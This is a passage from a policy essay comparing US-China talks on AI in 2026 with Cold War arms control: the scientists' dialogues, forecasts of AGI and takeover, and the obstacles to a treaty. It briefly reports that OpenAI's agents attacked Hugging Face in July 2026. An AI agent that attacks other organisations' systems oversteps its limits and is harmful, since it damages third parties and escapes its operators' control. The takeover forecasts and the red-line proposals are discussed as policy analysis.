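| A memorandum on communication between the militaries in a crisis | September 2026 | The Chinese list, as something the militaries agree to conclude "as soon as possible" |
| AI should stay under human control | November 2026 | Xinhua, as a remark by Xi |
| "Joint guardrails" | November 2026 | A spoken remark by Trump |
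| Humans always take part in military decisions that use AI | November 2026 | Bessent, on television |

The military agreement would cover all weapons, which goes well beyond the 2024 pledge, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Xi's remark is better documented but shows little change in China's position. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a policy statement of October 2023, already asked developers to make sure that AI always remains under human control. Like the Soviet calls for complete disarmament, that phrase does not commit anyone to a limit that others could measure. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI a few days after the September visit. China would probably not have described the dialogue this way if it were preparing to restrict AI.

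The closest Soviet parallel is March 1967, when Johnson announced that Moscow would discuss limits on missiles. Johnson and Kosygin had by then agreed that the talks would be about limits, which the present American and Chinese governments have not done.

### What the scientists have agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have got further on paper. Since October 2023, many of the best-known have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Like the Pugwash conferences, these are Track II talks, which are unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

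| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should register the most powerful models; developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own |
| Venice, September 2024 | States should prepare together for AI emergencies and pay for research on verification |
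| Shanghai, July 2025 | States should set red lines that others can verify; developers should show that a model is safe before they release it |

The Beijing statement said that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. In one respect the new group did better than the Soviet and American scientists who met in Moscow in December 1967, who could agree only on a list of questions. The new group produced joint recommendations at each meeting.

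Agreement in the AI dialogues may have come easily because the organizers invited people who were already worried. The 1967 meeting included Shchukin, a skeptic who later helped negotiate the ABM Treaty. The AI dialogues would probably achieve more, though they would produce fewer joint statements, if they included similar skeptics, such as the engineers in charge of the largest training runs or officers who want AI weapons.

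Their Chinese members seem to have better access to power than the Western ones. In June 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor who has taken part, has headed an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Hinton and Bengio both work in Canada, and no Western participant seems to have the access to Trump that Wiesner had to Johnson. Evangelista stressed how hard it was for American scientists to be heard in Washington. It may be even harder now, because the companies building AI have their own experts and their own access to the White House.

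The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University run an older channel that deals more directly with weapons. They have held talks on AI and national security since 2019, with former officials and military officers among the participants. The talks began several years before Biden and Xi made their nuclear pledge, so they could have helped to prepare it. As with Pugwash, though, the timing and the participants' connections do not prove that they did.

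### How much time is there?

Informed people disagree about this by decades. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The same month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he means an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can.

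In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report a much later forecast from 2,778 researchers, who together gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The researchers answered in late 2023 and would probably give an earlier date now. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities grow quickly, because organizations are slow to change how they work. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but it is less reassuring about AI systems that attack computers, because they don't need anyone to reorganize a business first.

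These forecasts concern different events. Reaching an ordinary human level of ability is different from a takeover, and the 2047 date is for a much higher standard than Legg's. Still, they give a reasonable range of deadlines to test, so the table below compares the Soviet stages with periods of three, five and ten years from December 2026.

| If December 2026 is like ... | Soviet time from there to the treaty | Without the 13-month delay of 1968–69 | 3 years? | 5 years? | 10 years? |
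|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1964, first approach | 8 years 4 months | 7 years 3 months | No | No | Yes |
| January 1966, internal review | about 6 years 5 months | about 5 years 3 months | No | No | Yes |
| March 1967, agreement to discuss | 5 years 3 months | 4 years 1 month | No | Only without the delay | Yes |
| July 1968, agreement to negotiate limits | 3 years 11 months | 2 years 9 months | Only without the delay | Yes | Yes |
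| November 1969, first negotiating session | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 6 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the match with March 1967 is right, ten years would be enough at the Soviet pace, and five would be enough with some luck. Three years would also require avoiding the deadlock over offensive weapons. The other steps took 36 months: 16 to reach a firm agreement to negotiate, 3 to reach the first date Kosygin proposed, 5 to reach a shared idea of the limit, and 12 for drafting. At that pace, the process would end in December 2029, about when Christiano's three years run out, with no time for a crisis or unexpected dispute.

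Legg's date, the end of 2027, is less than thirteen months away, which leaves no realistic time for a treaty. The Soviets and Americans needed twelve months just to produce the text. On Legg's estimate, a treaty on the 36-month schedule would be at least 65 percent likely to arrive after Minimal AGI.

A late treaty could still be worth having. The 1972 agreements came too late to stop MIRVs but in time to stop missile defenses. But an advanced AI, unlike a MIRV, may help to build its successor, so the time remaining could shrink faster once governments have missed the first deadline.

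The two governments could reach smaller agreements in time even if the shortest forecasts are right. The nuclear pledge came six months after Dean's appeal, and the governments could make the incident channel work within weeks if they wanted to. Agreements like these would reduce some dangers, such as one government mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but they would not slow progress toward more powerful AI.

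### Why it might go faster

Leaders now meet far more often. After Glassboro, no American president met a Soviet leader until Nixon went to Moscow in 1972. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) described the first, in May, as probably one of four. Xi also seems to have more personal authority than Brezhnev did in 1970, so convincing Xi alone might be enough to change Chinese policy.

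Public incidents can also speed up agreement. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel about two months later, after weeks of calls for stricter rules from well-known people in technology and politics (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a close Cold War precedent. It frightened the American and Soviet governments, and eight months later they agreed to set up the hot line.

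But the hot line did not lead quickly to limits on weapons. The ABM Treaty came almost nine years after the hot line agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. That is a good reason to have a channel, even if it does not bring a treaty closer.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is more encouraging. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in less than two weeks that July, because their governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and because they left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to inspect. Negotiators of an AI treaty could save time the same way by starting with what they can check from outside, such as the largest data centers. But this would leave out smaller sites, where a violator could train a model more slowly or with better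 methods.

### Why it might go slower

Technology may change faster than negotiators can write an agreement, as it did when the United States began deploying MIRVs during SALT. AI changes faster than missiles did. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall about sixteenfold in two and a half years, the time the SALT negotiations with the Soviets took. A cap that seemed strict when talks began might be loose by the time the two governments signed it.

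China also remains behind in advanced chips, and the United States is trying to keep it there. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Chinese leaders cannot be sure they will ever be able to negotiate as equals, whereas Soviet leaders could see parity coming and knew roughly when they would reach it.

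That uncertainty gives Beijing a reason to delay. Both Chinese texts describe the goal as a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". CSIS thinks Xi emphasizes this idea mainly to prolong the trade truce, hold off new tariffs and export controls, and gain "more time and strategic space" for China. If so, Beijing may welcome a long dialogue on AI but be in no hurry to finish it.

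Linking the AI dialogue to economic talks adds another risk. The Treasury leads the American side, and the two teams discussed AI in September during consultations on economics and trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This arrangement guarantees that powerful officials take part, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks, much as Kosygin used Vietnam to put off talks on missiles.

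Private ownership would add a stage that the Soviet case did not have. A president who promised to cap training runs would need the power to make American companies obey, and would probably have to get some of it from Congress. If Congress acted only after the treaty was ready, every path in the table would take longer.

### Persuading Washington

In 1967 the Americans proposed limits and the Soviets resisted, but on AI the Chinese president talks about safeguards while the American president objects to them. In September, Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Eight weeks later he spoke of joint guardrails, but on the same day he told the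 other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

These positions are compatible if Trump wants an understanding with China alone and no international body. They may also mean he has not decided. Either way, the American government is now harder to persuade than the Chinese, because the country that is ahead has more to give up. Xi is badly placed to persuade Trump. He has not proposed a cap that would also bind Chinese companies, and American officials can suspect him of wanting to slow a competitor, as Kosygin suspected Johnson of trying to freeze an American lead. Trump would be more likely to listen to American engineers who told him they could not control the systems they were building.

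Convincing one president would not be enough. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The ABM Treaty passed 88 to 2 in August 1972, but it limited Safeguard, a program that half the Senate had tried to stop three years earlier, and AI has far more support in American business than Safeguard did. Trump could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but his successor could drop it. Even that agreement might not be ready in time for him to sign. If talks on limits opened in mid-2027 and took as long as SALT did, they would end around the beginning of 2030, a year after Trump leaves office.
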